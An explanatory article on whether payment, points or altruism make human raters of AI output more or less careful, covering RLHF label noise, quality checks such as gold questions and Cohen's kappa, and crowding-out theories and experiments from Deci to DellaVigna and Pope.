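# How payment, gamification and altruism change the quality of human evaluations of AI

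## Who judges AI systems, and how is careful judgment measured?

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system produces. Developers use these judgments to train models, compare them and look for failures before release. Researchers also use them as the standard for checking automatic tests. Some evaluators earn an hourly wage, some play for points or prizes, and many volunteer out of curiosity or a wish to help.

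A *rater* is a person who judges an AI system's output, paid or not, while *evaluator* also includes testers and question writers. A judgment is *careful* when the rater did the checking the task needs and then reported what they concluded. A rater can fall short through lack of effort, by skimming two answers and clicking on one, or through dishonesty, by reading both closely and then reporting whichever choice pays better.

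### The work and the people who do it

Much of the work is comparison, in which a rater reads a request and two responses from a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) and picks the better one. The choice is then used in training. In scoring, the rater grades a single output. In December 2026 micro1, a platform for AI-training work, offered business consultants $40 to $120 an hour to judge AI-written sales proposals and pitch decks, according to AITraining.jobs' *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur, Sales, Marketing & Business Strategy (Domain Expert) at micro1*.

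Other evaluators, called red-teamers, try to make a system fail, for instance by prompting it to give dangerous instructions. Benchmark writers create the fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare models. The start-up Mercor offered $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing benchmarks on mineral-exploration data, as AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* shows. In oversight, a person checks an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. Programmers do this when they read an AI agent's code before accepting it, usually for their ordinary salary.

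Paid work of this kind has become an industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recruit experts through Mercor, which has found part-time contracts for tens of thousands of people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts the number at 30,000 contractors, who together receive more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, and recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The median across 3,262 advertised rates was much lower, at $50 an hour, in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed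 writers, people working a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Ordinary users also judge AI systems, mostly without pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its training data may include user feedback and bug reports. *Users as Annotators* (2025) is about the preference labels users supply when they compare responses.

A geophysicist paid $85 an hour and an unpaid user who clicks a thumbs-down button have different reasons to judge carefully. *Intrinsic motivation* means doing a task because it is interesting or feels worth doing, including out of a wish to help. An *extrinsic incentive* is a reward or penalty that someone else attaches to the task, such as pay, points or a rank. Most people have both kinds of reason. The geophysicist may want the fee and be curious whether a model can read a survey map, and an unpaid volunteer has an extrinsic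 incentive if a website ranks its volunteers.

### How much of the judging do machines do?

Researchers leave a growing part of the work to "LLM judges", language models that compare or score the output of other models. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) analyzes research papers on generating long texts. Half of the papers in its hand-checked set used LLM judges, and a fifth of those relied on them for some qualities that no person rated. The share of all papers with human evaluation stayed at about 20% while the share studying long texts rose from around 30% to 50%, so a falling proportion of the long-text papers included human evaluation.

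People now also evaluate AI judges. At EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, the share of papers in which both AI judges and people rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. These comparisons are only as reliable as their human evaluations, and *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found no obvious improvement in how the studies reported them.

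No comparable count exists for commercial models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists both human annotation and synthetic data among Anthropic's sources, but the list doesn't give their proportions. After 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). AI labels are cheap, which gives developers a reason to use more of them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) concentrates on datasets in which AI labels outnumber human ones for this reason, and uses the human labels to correct the AI judge's bias. In such a dataset, a careless human label can do more harm than it would in a large set of human labels, because it also distorts the correction.

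### How a careless label enters a model

A language model starts by learning to predict text from a large collection of writing. It can then continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Most developers close this gap with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that they depend on it heavily. Raters compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer. The language model then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, but they start from the same human choices.

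*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each record in a preference dataset as four items: the request, the two responses and a label that is 1 or 0. The record doesn't show how carefully the rater checked the responses. Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a medical study, and the better-written one reverses the study's finding. A rater who opens the study will reject that summary, but one who skims will probably pick it, and the dataset won't distinguish that label from one based on ten minutes of checking. Training on the skimmer's label then shifts the reward model slightly towards fluent, wrong summaries, and the language model shifts the same way.

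One such label among millions hardly matters unless many raters share the habit behind it. A shared habit is hard to trace afterwards because developers pool the labels of many raters and often add AI-generated data. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite several studies that put the noise in preference data above 20% in many datasets. They also reproduce results from Gao and colleagues, whose summarising and dialogue models got worse as the training labels got noisier.

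### What the usual measures catch

**Accuracy on gold questions.** A gold question has a known answer and is mixed in with ordinary questions to check the rater, and sometimes to set a bonus. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good gold question has a certain answer and looks like the questions around it. They tested the second point with 90 raters on Prolific. Some gold questions were ordinary comparisons with a clear winner, while others contained a giveaway instruction such as "Please select the first option". They then compared accuracy on the remaining items between raters who passed every gold question and raters who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the gold questions that looked ordinary, so those were better at identifying weak raters.

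Test questions need an obvious winner, so they are mostly easy, and a rater who handles them well may still guess on hard ones. The answer key can also be wrong. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collect error estimates for well-known datasets that researchers treat as correct: 5.8% for the image collection ImageNet, and 23.9% for TACRED, a set of sentences labelled with the relations between people and organisations.

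**Agreement between raters.** The simplest version is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same label. Its weakness is luck. Say two raters each mark 90 of 100 chatbot answers as safe. Even if both hand out their labels at random, they will agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that could remain:

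κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters actually agree on 85% of the answers, κ is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their 85% agreement is therefore only a little better than chance.

Kappa cannot detect a mistake that every rater makes. If all the raters skim and prefer the fluent summary that reverses the finding, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. Klie and colleagues warn that agreement "is no panacea" for this reason, and they recommend also inspecting a sample of labels by hand. It is just as easy to mistake disagreement for carelessness. Careful raters may disagree because some like short answers and others want detail, and a developer who discards the minority label then loses a careful judgment.

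**Precision and recall** suit work in which the evaluator looks for flaws. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the evaluator reported. If a program has ten bugs and an evaluator makes five reports, four of them correct, precision is 80% and recall is 40%. Either figure is easy to inflate on its own. An evaluator can get perfect precision by reporting only one certain bug, or perfect recall by flagging every line. A more serious problem is that calculating recall requires a full list of the real flaws, which nobody has in red-teaming because the purpose of the exercise is to find them.

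**Time spent** is a weak measure of care except in extreme cases, such as when a rater compares two long essays in four seconds and so cannot have read them. A specialist may immediately spot an error that a newcomer never finds, and a long gap may mean that the rater was thinking hard or taking a phone call. Klie and colleagues mention projects that discard annotations that took improbably long.

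"Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild" draws on 591 papers that introduced text datasets, most of which did not involve rating AI output. It judged quality management subpar in 30% of the papers it assessed. The problem is probably no smaller for preference labels, which often have no correct answer to check against.

### When carelessness looks like a weak preference

Liu, Wang and colleagues add the rater's effort to the standard description of a preference label. In their model, which Liu, Cai and colleagues also use, the rater is in one of two states on each comparison. With probability θ the rater judges properly and chooses response A with probability p, the rate at which careful raters choose it. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. The expected share of votes for A is therefore

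θ × p + (1 − θ) × 0.5

Suppose careful raters prefer A 80% of the time and θ is 0.6, so four judgments in ten are guesses. The observed share for A is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Fully careful raters who split 68 to 32 would produce the same share, as would raters who prefer A 95% of the time when paying attention but pay attention only 40% of the time, so the votes on this one comparison are not enough to tell the three cases apart.

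The loss also affects the reward model, which developers commonly fit with the Bradley-Terry formula. In this formula, the gap between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. If raters prefer response A 80% of the time, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39; at 68%, it is about 0.75. Response A still ranks higher, but the training signal in its favour has shrunk by nearly half.

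Checking against an expert is slow for the same reason. If the expert also prefers A 80% of the time, a fully careful rater will match the expert on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of such comparisons, and the rater with θ = 0.6 will match on about 61%. With 100 checks, chance alone moves either figure by about five points. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checks would be needed on four real datasets and found that, even under optimistic assumptions, three of them required between 100 and 500 per rater. They point out that a company that can afford so many expert checks could have the experts do the rating instead.

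Careless raters do not necessarily answer at random. In a second version of the model by Liu, Cai and colleagues, low effort shrinks the score gap that the rater perceives, so close calls suffer most. With θ at 0.6, a comparison that careful raters decide 80 to 20 becomes 70 to 30, almost the same as in the coin-flip version. The two versions differ more on easy items. Where careful raters choose A 99% of the time, the coin-flip rater chooses it 79% of the time and the rater who perceives a smaller gap chooses it 94% of the time. Gold questions are easy items, so they would quickly expose the coin-flip rater, but the other rater might well pass them.

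Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice, which checks their care without an expert or an answer key. If a careful rater repeats their choice 95% of the time, the model predicts 77% for a rater with θ = 0.6. That 18-point gap is much wider than the seven points in the expert example. The method depends on guesses being random, because a rater who always picks the longer response will pick it again and get a perfect score.

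## Why might a reward make someone judge less carefully?

Suppose volunteers check chatbot answers for a research project and judge 90% of them correctly. The project then starts paying $0.50 an answer, and accuracy falls to 80%. The volunteers may have stopped enjoying the work. They may still care but hurry, because the project pays the same for each answer however carefully they check it. People who only want the money may have joined. Some raters may know the right answer but report a different one that they expect the project to accept. If a large bonus depends on their score, a few may be too nervous to think clearly.

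Strictly, *crowding out* covers only the loss of enjoyment or goodwill, in which an extrinsic incentive weakens existing intrinsic or altruistic motivation, though people often use the term for all five of these. The distinction affects what the project should do next, because an hourly rate might be enough if its volunteers are only hurrying, but a different pay rule may not bring back interest they have lost.

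### Lost motivation

According to psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. Someone who spends an evening checking chatbot answers without pay concludes that the work must interest them, while someone who does it for $15 can attribute it to the money and gives less credit to their own interest. Psychologists call this overjustification. It should happen only when the person expected the reward, because a surprise payment afterwards cannot have been the reason for the work.

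Cognitive evaluation theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that a reward weakens intrinsic motivation when it feels *controlling*, like an attempt to steer people, and strengthens it when it feels *informative*, like news that they are good at something. A rater who must finish 40 comparisons to receive $20 may well feel controlled, while a note saying that they caught an error three other raters missed should make them feel competent. A performance bonus can feel both controlling and informative, since the rater works towards a target but also learns that they reached it. It should therefore weaken motivation less than pay for simply finishing, and a flat fee for turning up should weaken it very little.

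*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) found that performance rewards reduced people's later voluntary work by 0.28 standard deviations and completion rewards reduced it by 0.36, which roughly fits the theory. But other experiments have recorded changes in motivation with no change in how controlled or competent people felt, which the theory has trouble explaining. Neither theory predicts that rewards will do much damage on a dull task, because people have little interest in it to lose.

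Economists have tried to explain the same loss without assuming that people dislike rewards. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, treat pay as information about the task. The person offering a reward often knows more about the work than the person doing it, and has more reason to offer one if the work is unpleasant, so a worker can infer from a generous bonus that the work is probably unpleasant. In their model, a person takes on a task if the chance of success, multiplied by the sum of the bonus and the personal value of success, is at least as large as the effort they expect the task to take.

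Say a volunteer values a successfully checked batch at $3, has an 80% chance of success and expects the effort to cost the equivalent of $2. The expected benefit is 0.8 × $3 = $2.40, so the volunteer does the work for free. The project then adds a $1 bonus for success, which raises the expected benefit to 0.8 × $4 = $3.20. The volunteer takes the bonus as a sign that the work is less pleasant than they thought and raises their estimate of the cost to $3. They still take the batch. But when the project drops the bonus, the expected benefit returns to $2.40 but the cost estimate stays at $3, so the volunteer stops.

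As in this example, a larger bonus in the model still gets more work done while it lasts, and the damage comes afterwards. The effect also depends on the people running the project knowing something that the rater doesn't. A newcomer might learn a lot about how tedious the work is from the size of a bonus, but someone who has rated a thousand chatbot answers already knows. Bénabou and Tirole also warn that if employers offer the largest bonuses for the worst tasks, someone comparing bonuses with results may conclude that bonuses reduce effort, even when each one increased it. Anyone who compares pay and accuracy across different kinds of rating work could make the same mistake.

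### When pay spoils the look of generosity

In a later model, Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), turn from the task to the person's reputation. An unpaid volunteer looks generous, but once the work is paid, other people can't tell whether the volunteer came to help or for the money. With the letters changed for readability, each person chooses the contribution *a* that makes this expression as large as possible:

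(g + m·y)·a − C(a) + α·E(g | a, y) − β·E(m | a, y)

- **a** is how much the person contributes, for instance the number of answers they check.
- **g** is how much they value contributing for its own sake.
- **m** is how much they value money, and **y** is the pay for each unit, so (g + m·y)·a is the direct benefit of the work.
- **C(a)** is the cost in time and effort.
- **E(g | a, y)** is how generous observers think the person is after seeing the contribution and the pay rate. **α** is how much the person cares about that opinion, and it grows with the number of people who will see or hear of the work.
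- **E(m | a, y)** is how money-minded observers think the person is, and **β** is how much the person minds. The term has a minus sign because nobody wants to look greedy.

Pay enters the expression twice, because it increases the direct benefit of contributing and also changes what a contribution reveals. In the simplest version, generosity (g) and desire for money (m) are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread across people. Observers then give a contribution a weight of 1/(1 + y²) as evidence of generosity, where y is the level of pay. The weight is 1 without pay, 0.5 when y is 1 and 0.2 when y is 2.

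Suppose the cost is a²/2, the person has g = 4, m = 1 and α = 4, and worry about looking greedy plays no role. At pay rate y, the person's best choice is to give 4 + y + 4/(1 + y²) answers. That is 8 answers without pay, 7 when y is 1, 6.8 when y is 2, 7.4 when y is 3 and 8.2 when y is 4. Any pay rate between about 0.3 and 3.7 produces less work than no pay. If α is small enough, the dip disappears and pay only increases the contribution.

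Few people learn who rated a chatbot's answer, so reputation among friends and colleagues probably matters little to most raters. But Bénabou and Tirole offer a second reading of their formula, in which the observer is the same person later on, so it can also apply to an anonymous rater. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past conduct, much as Bem described.

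The model is also relevant to points and public rankings. Praise encourages good deeds by making them more visible, but people differ in how much they want admiration. Observers may therefore suspect that a highly ranked volunteer is motivated by the rank.

This model doesn't fully fit rating work, because the amount *a* is something that observers can see and an employer can pay for. A rater who skims 20 answers makes the same visible contribution as one who checks them, so a spoiled reputation would more easily explain why raters judge fewer answers than why they judge carelessly. It explains carelessness only if raters' opinion of themselves depends on how well they checked.

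### Effort goes where the reward is

A reward for one part of a job draws attention away from the other parts, so a rater can become less careful while remaining fully motivated. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of teachers who earn more when their students' test scores rise. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In rating work, an employer can easily count finished items but can hardly see the checking behind them.

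Take a *piece rate*, which is payment for each completed item, of $0.50. A fast rater does 30 items an hour at 70% accuracy, with 21 correct answers and 9 errors. A careful rater does 10 an hour at 90%, with 9 correct answers and 1 error. Their hourly earnings under several pay rules are:

| Pay rule | Fast rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 per item | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| $0.50 per item, plus $0.50 per correct answer | $25.50 | $9.50 |
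| $0.50 per item, minus $1.25 per error | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| $0.50 per item, minus $1.50 per error | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| $15 per hour | $15.00 | $15.00 |

Here, even a bonus for correct answers increases the fast rater's advantage, because the fast rater produces more than twice as many of them. A penalty for errors favours care only if it exceeds $1.25 per error. At that level neither rater earns a reasonable wage, so the employer would have to add an hourly payment, which would not change the difference between their earnings. The employer can penalise only the errors it finds. If only one item in ten is a gold question, the penalty for each detected error has to exceed $12.50, and must be higher still if the gold questions are so easy that the fast rater seldom misses them.

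Combining several quick answers does not make up for the lost accuracy in this example, even though a fast rater can judge the same ten items three times in an hour. If three fast raters each judge every item and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time, compared with 90% for the careful rater. Using three fast raters also costs $15 instead of $5. The majority is right even less often when the raters share a bad habit.

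Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but it gives nobody a reason to work hard. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe when it is still the best choice. In their model, a worker divides attention between a part of the job the employer can measure and a part the employer cannot, and the result is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. Any reward for the measured part draws all the worker's attention to it. Workers on a fixed wage have no reason to prefer either part and are willing to divide their time as instructed.

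This result depends on the assumption that workers don't mind working up to some limit and need an incentive only beyond it. The assumption holds for a rater who will read both responses properly because they were instructed to. If a rater does nothing without a direct reward, a fixed wage will get them to show up but not to read the responses.

The model's conclusion is also stark because it assumes that attention to one part of the task always takes attention from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the conclusion can reverse when doing one part makes the other easier. For example, raters who have looked up a disputed fact can quickly write a good explanation of their choice. Paying for good explanations might therefore lead raters to check more facts, even though the employer never observes the checking.

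### Pay changes who takes part

Accuracy can fall even if no one becomes less careful. Suppose 100 volunteers judge at 90% accuracy, and payment attracts 300 new people who judge at 75%. If everyone rates the same number of items, average accuracy drops to about 79%, although the original volunteers work as they did before. This is a *selection effect*, in which the incentive changes the results by changing who takes part.

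In Bénabou and Tirole's reputation model, a reward can attract people who care more about money while driving away some who are more public-spirited. They cite William Upton's 1973 finding that a cash offer attracted new blood donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free. Selection can also improve judgment, since a lawyer who would never rate legal answers as a hobby may do it for several hundred dollars an hour.

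A piece rate can change the mix of labels even if no one joins or leaves. If the fast rater and the careful rater each work for an hour, the fast one supplies 30 of the 40 labels, and 75% of all the labels are correct. If the employer limits each rater to 10 items, 80% are correct. An analyst who looks only at the dataset could easily mistake the lower accuracy for a fall in effort.

### Reporting what pays

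*Strategic labeling* means giving the answer that earns the most or has the most influence instead of the answer one believes. A bonus for agreeing with other raters, for example, can lead someone who holds a minority view to label strategically. This may take more work than honest rating, because the rater has to judge the responses and also guess which answer will bring the reward.

Payment for finding faults creates a similar temptation. Suppose a company pays $50 for every accepted report of a dangerous chatbot answer, and its reviewers wrongly accept one in five reports of harmless answers. A false report then earns $10 on average. If it takes $5 worth of time to write, a tester who knows the answer is harmless still makes an average profit of $5 by reporting it.

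People sometimes manipulate the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her students test answers to improve her own performance rating. They note that when people can manipulate a measure at some cost to themselves, the employer has to weaken the reward, which reduces both manipulation and genuine effort.

### Pressure

Very high stakes can lower performance even though the person tries harder. A worried rater may think about the bonus instead of the two responses, or second-guess a judgment they would normally make well. John Condry and James Chambers, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote, wrote that rewards "often distract attention from the process of task activity". The problem should be worst on items where the rater must keep several things in mind, such as a long proof or a program with interacting parts.

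Most rating work pays too little per item for nervousness to affect judgment much. It is more likely to matter when a whole week's bonus, or the rater's place on a project, depends on ten gold questions, or when testers compete for a large prize in a few hours. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that small payments reduced performance on questions from an IQ test, while sufficiently large ones did not. Nervousness is an unlikely explanation of their result, because it should do more harm as the reward grows.

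### How to tell them apart

An experimenter can rule out the possibility that pay changed who signed up by recruiting raters before mentioning pay and then offering it to a random half. If accuracy falls when a project advertises payment, but not when an experimenter assigns it to people who have already signed up, the fall came from a change in who took part. The experimenter must also keep raters who later quit in the comparison, since pay may lead certain people to leave.

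To detect diverted effort, the experimenter must secretly audit an aspect of the work that the pay rule does not reward. If a piece rate diverts effort, people should complete more items at lower audited quality, and quality should recover as soon as hourly pay replaces the piece rate. Bénabou and Tirole point out that diverted effort cannot explain why people who have received a reward later report less interest in the task.

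Raters who label strategically report something other than what they believe. The experimenter can test for this by asking them again, in private and with no money at stake, which response is better. Strategic raters will give a more accurate answer without rereading, whereas raters who skimmed will have no better answer to give. The errors strategic raters made when paid should also lean towards whatever brought the reward.

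A study can test whether pressure lowers accuracy by comparing the same people under moderate and very large rewards. If it does, accuracy should fall with the larger reward while time and effort hold steady or increase, and it should recover when the reward is reduced.

If a reward has reduced raters' motivation, then after payment stops they should do less unpaid work, or check less carefully, than raters who were never paid. The two groups need to have done similar amounts of work, because people who rated three times as many items for money may just be bored. An experimenter can also separate the two economic models by telling raters that a coin toss decided who would get paid. Raters then can't infer from the payment how unpleasant the task is, so any harm from bad news should disappear, while harm to the rater's image could remain.

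Lost motivation is the only one of these explanations that requires the rater to have cared beforehand. Someone with no interest in AI can still rush to earn more at a piece rate, sign up for the money, slant an answer or panic over a bonus. An experimenter can test this by measuring raters' interest before offering any reward. If accuracy falls as much among raters who had no interest as among those who did, lost motivation cannot be the main cause.

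## Do experiments show that payment crowds out motivation?

Researchers have made three claims about how payment can do harm. The first is that people perform worse while a reward is on offer, which would affect every project that pays its raters. The second is that people do less after a reward ends than if nobody had ever paid them, which matters only if a project stops paying and still needs the work. The third, made by some economists, is that people perform worse for a very small payment than for none, which matters only if a project offers token sums.

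Most of the experiments used puzzles, drawings, test questions or sales. In the one closest to rating AI output, volunteers tasted and evaluated cookies.

### Blood donors, puzzles and drawings

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss started the modern debate with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compares the blood supply in Britain, where donors were unpaid, with that in the United States, where many people sold their blood. Titmuss argued that payment put off people who wanted to help. He also thought it made the blood less safe, because someone who needed the money had a reason to hide an illness such as hepatitis. A blood bank faced much the same problem as an employer of raters, since it could count the pints but had to trust what donors told it. But Titmuss ran no experiment, and the two countries differed in many other ways.

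Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) later tested the idea in Sweden by asking people to become blood donors and offering some of them about $7. The offer cut the share of women who agreed by almost half, but the drop disappeared when they could donate the money to charity. It had no significant effect on men. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed evidence from actual blood drives on 19 rewards and found that 18 increased donations.

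Edward Deci studied the question in the laboratory in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the procedure. Deci gave 24 students a puzzle in which they fitted solid pieces together to match a picture. Each student came for three sessions on different days. In the middle of each session, the experimenter told the student they could carry on with the puzzles, read a magazine or do anything else, then left the room for eight minutes. An observer secretly timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles. Nobody received money in the first session. In the second, Deci offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved, and in the third he told them that the budget had run out.

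Between the first and third sessions, the time students spent on puzzles when they were free to do something else fell more in the paid group than in the unpaid group. With so few people, the difference was only marginally significant. Ryan and colleagues concede that a journal would very likely reject the paper today. They add that students who expected the experimenter back in a few minutes may not have felt free to stop working on the puzzles.

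Deci's second experiment took place at a college newspaper with two teams of four headline writers. One team received $0.50 a headline for three weeks, and then the payments stopped. Over the following weeks, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its pay hardly improved. Deci treated speed as a sign of motivation. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, object that nobody assessed the quality of the headlines. The objection is serious when applying the result to rating, because a fast rater may be either motivated or skimming.

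In a third experiment, Deci praised students instead of paying them, and their interest did not decline, while the comparison group's did. In follow-up studies in 1972, he found that paying people simply for attending did not reduce the time they later spent on puzzles.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "good player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens back in the classroom. The children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the surprise. Since both rewarded groups received the same certificate, the promise must have reduced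 the children's interest in drawing.

Judges also gave lower marks to the pictures that children drew for the promised certificate, a rare early sign that a reward can reduce quality while people are working for it. But the children were only three to five years old, and *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that virtually all later studies in this tradition also used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children.

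### When a few cents did worse than nothing

Deci and Lepper looked mainly at what people did after a reward had ended, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, measured performance while the money was still on offer. They paid 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each, about $17, to spend 45 minutes on 50 problems from a university entrance test. They chose problems that depended more on effort than on knowledge. They divided the students into four groups of 40 and paid three groups extra for each correct answer.

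| Extra pay per correct answer | Average correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct | Average of the ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 28.4 | 6 | 43.0 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 | 40.1 |
| 1 shekel (about 28 cents) | 34.7 | 0 | 45.5 |
| 3 shekels (about 85 cents) | 34.1 | 0 | 45.0 |

Students who could earn 3 cents an answer got about five fewer right than students who could earn nothing extra. If the payment had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about 9% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Much of the difference came from students who barely tried. Eight people in the 3-cent group got no answers right, compared with four in the unpaid group. When Gneezy and Rustichini dropped everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers, the gap between the averages shrank to 2.4 answers (33.1 versus 30.7) and was not significant.

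This suggests that the tiny payment mostly led a few students to give up. If a few raters gave up in the same way, gold questions would quickly reveal it. This is a different problem from a whole workforce becoming slightly less careful.

The same pattern appeared when Gneezy and Rustichini sent pairs of high-school students door to door to collect for charity. Pairs who heard a talk about the importance of the cause collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were also promised a payment equal to 1% of their collection brought in 154, and those promised 10% brought in 219. The drop from 239 to 154 was again significant only at the 10% level. Few people expected a small payment to reduce performance. In a separate test, 46 of 53 students gave up part of their own earnings so that a partner taking the Haifa test would get the tiny payment.

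Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that an offer of money changes how people understand the request. A student paid only a $17 fee may feel obliged to make an honest effort, while one offered an extra 3 cents an answer sees the test as a badly paid job.

Rustichini later ran a similar experiment and did not find the dip in performance with very small payments. In *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, Dessí and Rustichini (2011) gave 278 students in Toulouse 27 visual reasoning problems from an IQ test. Students who received a €15 fee, with no mention of further pay, averaged 18.0 correct answers, and those who received the fee plus 1 cent an answer averaged 18.2. A third group received no fee but €1 an answer, and averaged 19.4. None of these differences was significant. Another group received only 1 cent an answer and also averaged 18.2.

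Dessí and Rustichini think the students tried hard in every group because they were curious about their IQ, whereas the entrance-test problems in Haifa would have been more familiar and less interesting. In a follow-up, 81 of the students took a second, shorter test knowing that money was at stake, and higher pay did improve their scores. The Toulouse students spent longer on the problems when they earned €1 an answer than when they received the fee and little or no extra pay, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. Extra time under a bonus is therefore weak evidence of better judgment.

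Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran a far larger test in *What Motivates Effort?* (2018). They recruited almost 10,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Those with no further reward averaged about 1,520 points. An extra cent for every 1,000 points, or less than two cents a person, raised the average to about 1,880. The average was about 2,030 with a cent for every 100 points, and about 2,180 with ten cents for every 100.

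When the money went to the Red Cross instead, people scored about 1,910 points at one cent per 100 points and almost exactly the same at ten cents. They seem to have cared that their work did some good, but not how much. A token reward worked about as well when it went to charity as when workers kept it, but a larger reward raised scores only when workers kept it.

DellaVigna and Pope may have found no dip in effort partly because pressing two keys is so dull that people had little enjoyment to lose. That may not be the full explanation, since Huffman and Bognanno cite an experiment by James Heyman and Dan Ariely in which low pay reduced effort even on a task designed to be unenjoyable. Another likely reason is that people on Mechanical Turk expect to work for money. An extra cent would not change how they saw the job, whereas it might well have changed how students in Haifa saw a test or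 how teenagers saw a charity collection. Paid raters on platforms such as Prolific also expect to work for money, while volunteers who check chatbot answers for a cause are more like the teenagers collecting for charity.

### The dispute over a hundred experiments

By the early 1990s psychologists had run about a hundred experiments in Deci's style. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined the results and concluded that rewards do not, on the whole, reduce intrinsic motivation. Two years later Robert Eisenberger and Cameron called the harm to motivation largely a myth. In 1999 Deci, Koestner and Ryan answered with their own meta-analysis of 128 experiments, which they summarise in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001).

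The table gives some of their averages in standard deviations. A negative number means that rewarded people showed less motivation than unrewarded ones. For example, if free puzzle time has a standard deviation of 150 seconds, an effect of −0.34 means that rewarded people spent about 51 fewer seconds on the puzzles.

| Reward | Free time spent on the task afterwards | Interest people reported |
|---|---|---|
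| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| All tangible rewards, such as money or prizes | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Tangible reward that came as a surprise | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Reward for attending, whatever the person did | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.21 (not significant) |
| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |

Their largest estimate, −0.88, may overstate how much an accuracy bonus would reduce motivation, because much of it may reflect people's disappointment with their own scores. The estimate comes from six experiments that tied the reward to performance and gave some people less than the full amount. Those people also learned that they had done badly, while the comparison groups heard nothing about their performance. In three other experiments, the unrewarded people also learned that they had done badly, and the reward made no significant difference.

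Deci and colleagues argue that Cameron and Pierce obscured the harm by pooling dull tasks with interesting ones. Cameron and Pierce had also discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with 4% in the newer analysis. The objection to pooling holds up, because in 11 experiments that included both kinds of task, rewards reduced the free time people later spent on interesting tasks by 0.68 standard deviations but had no significant effect on dull ones. A project can therefore expect little loss of motivation from paying people for its most tedious comparisons.

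Cameron and Pierce had also included measurements taken while people could still earn the reward. Deci and colleagues left these out because behaviour at that point mixes interest in the task with interest in the money. This is a sensible way to measure motivation, but it means that their analysis provides evidence only of harm after payment stops and doesn't test whether people perform worse while they are being paid.

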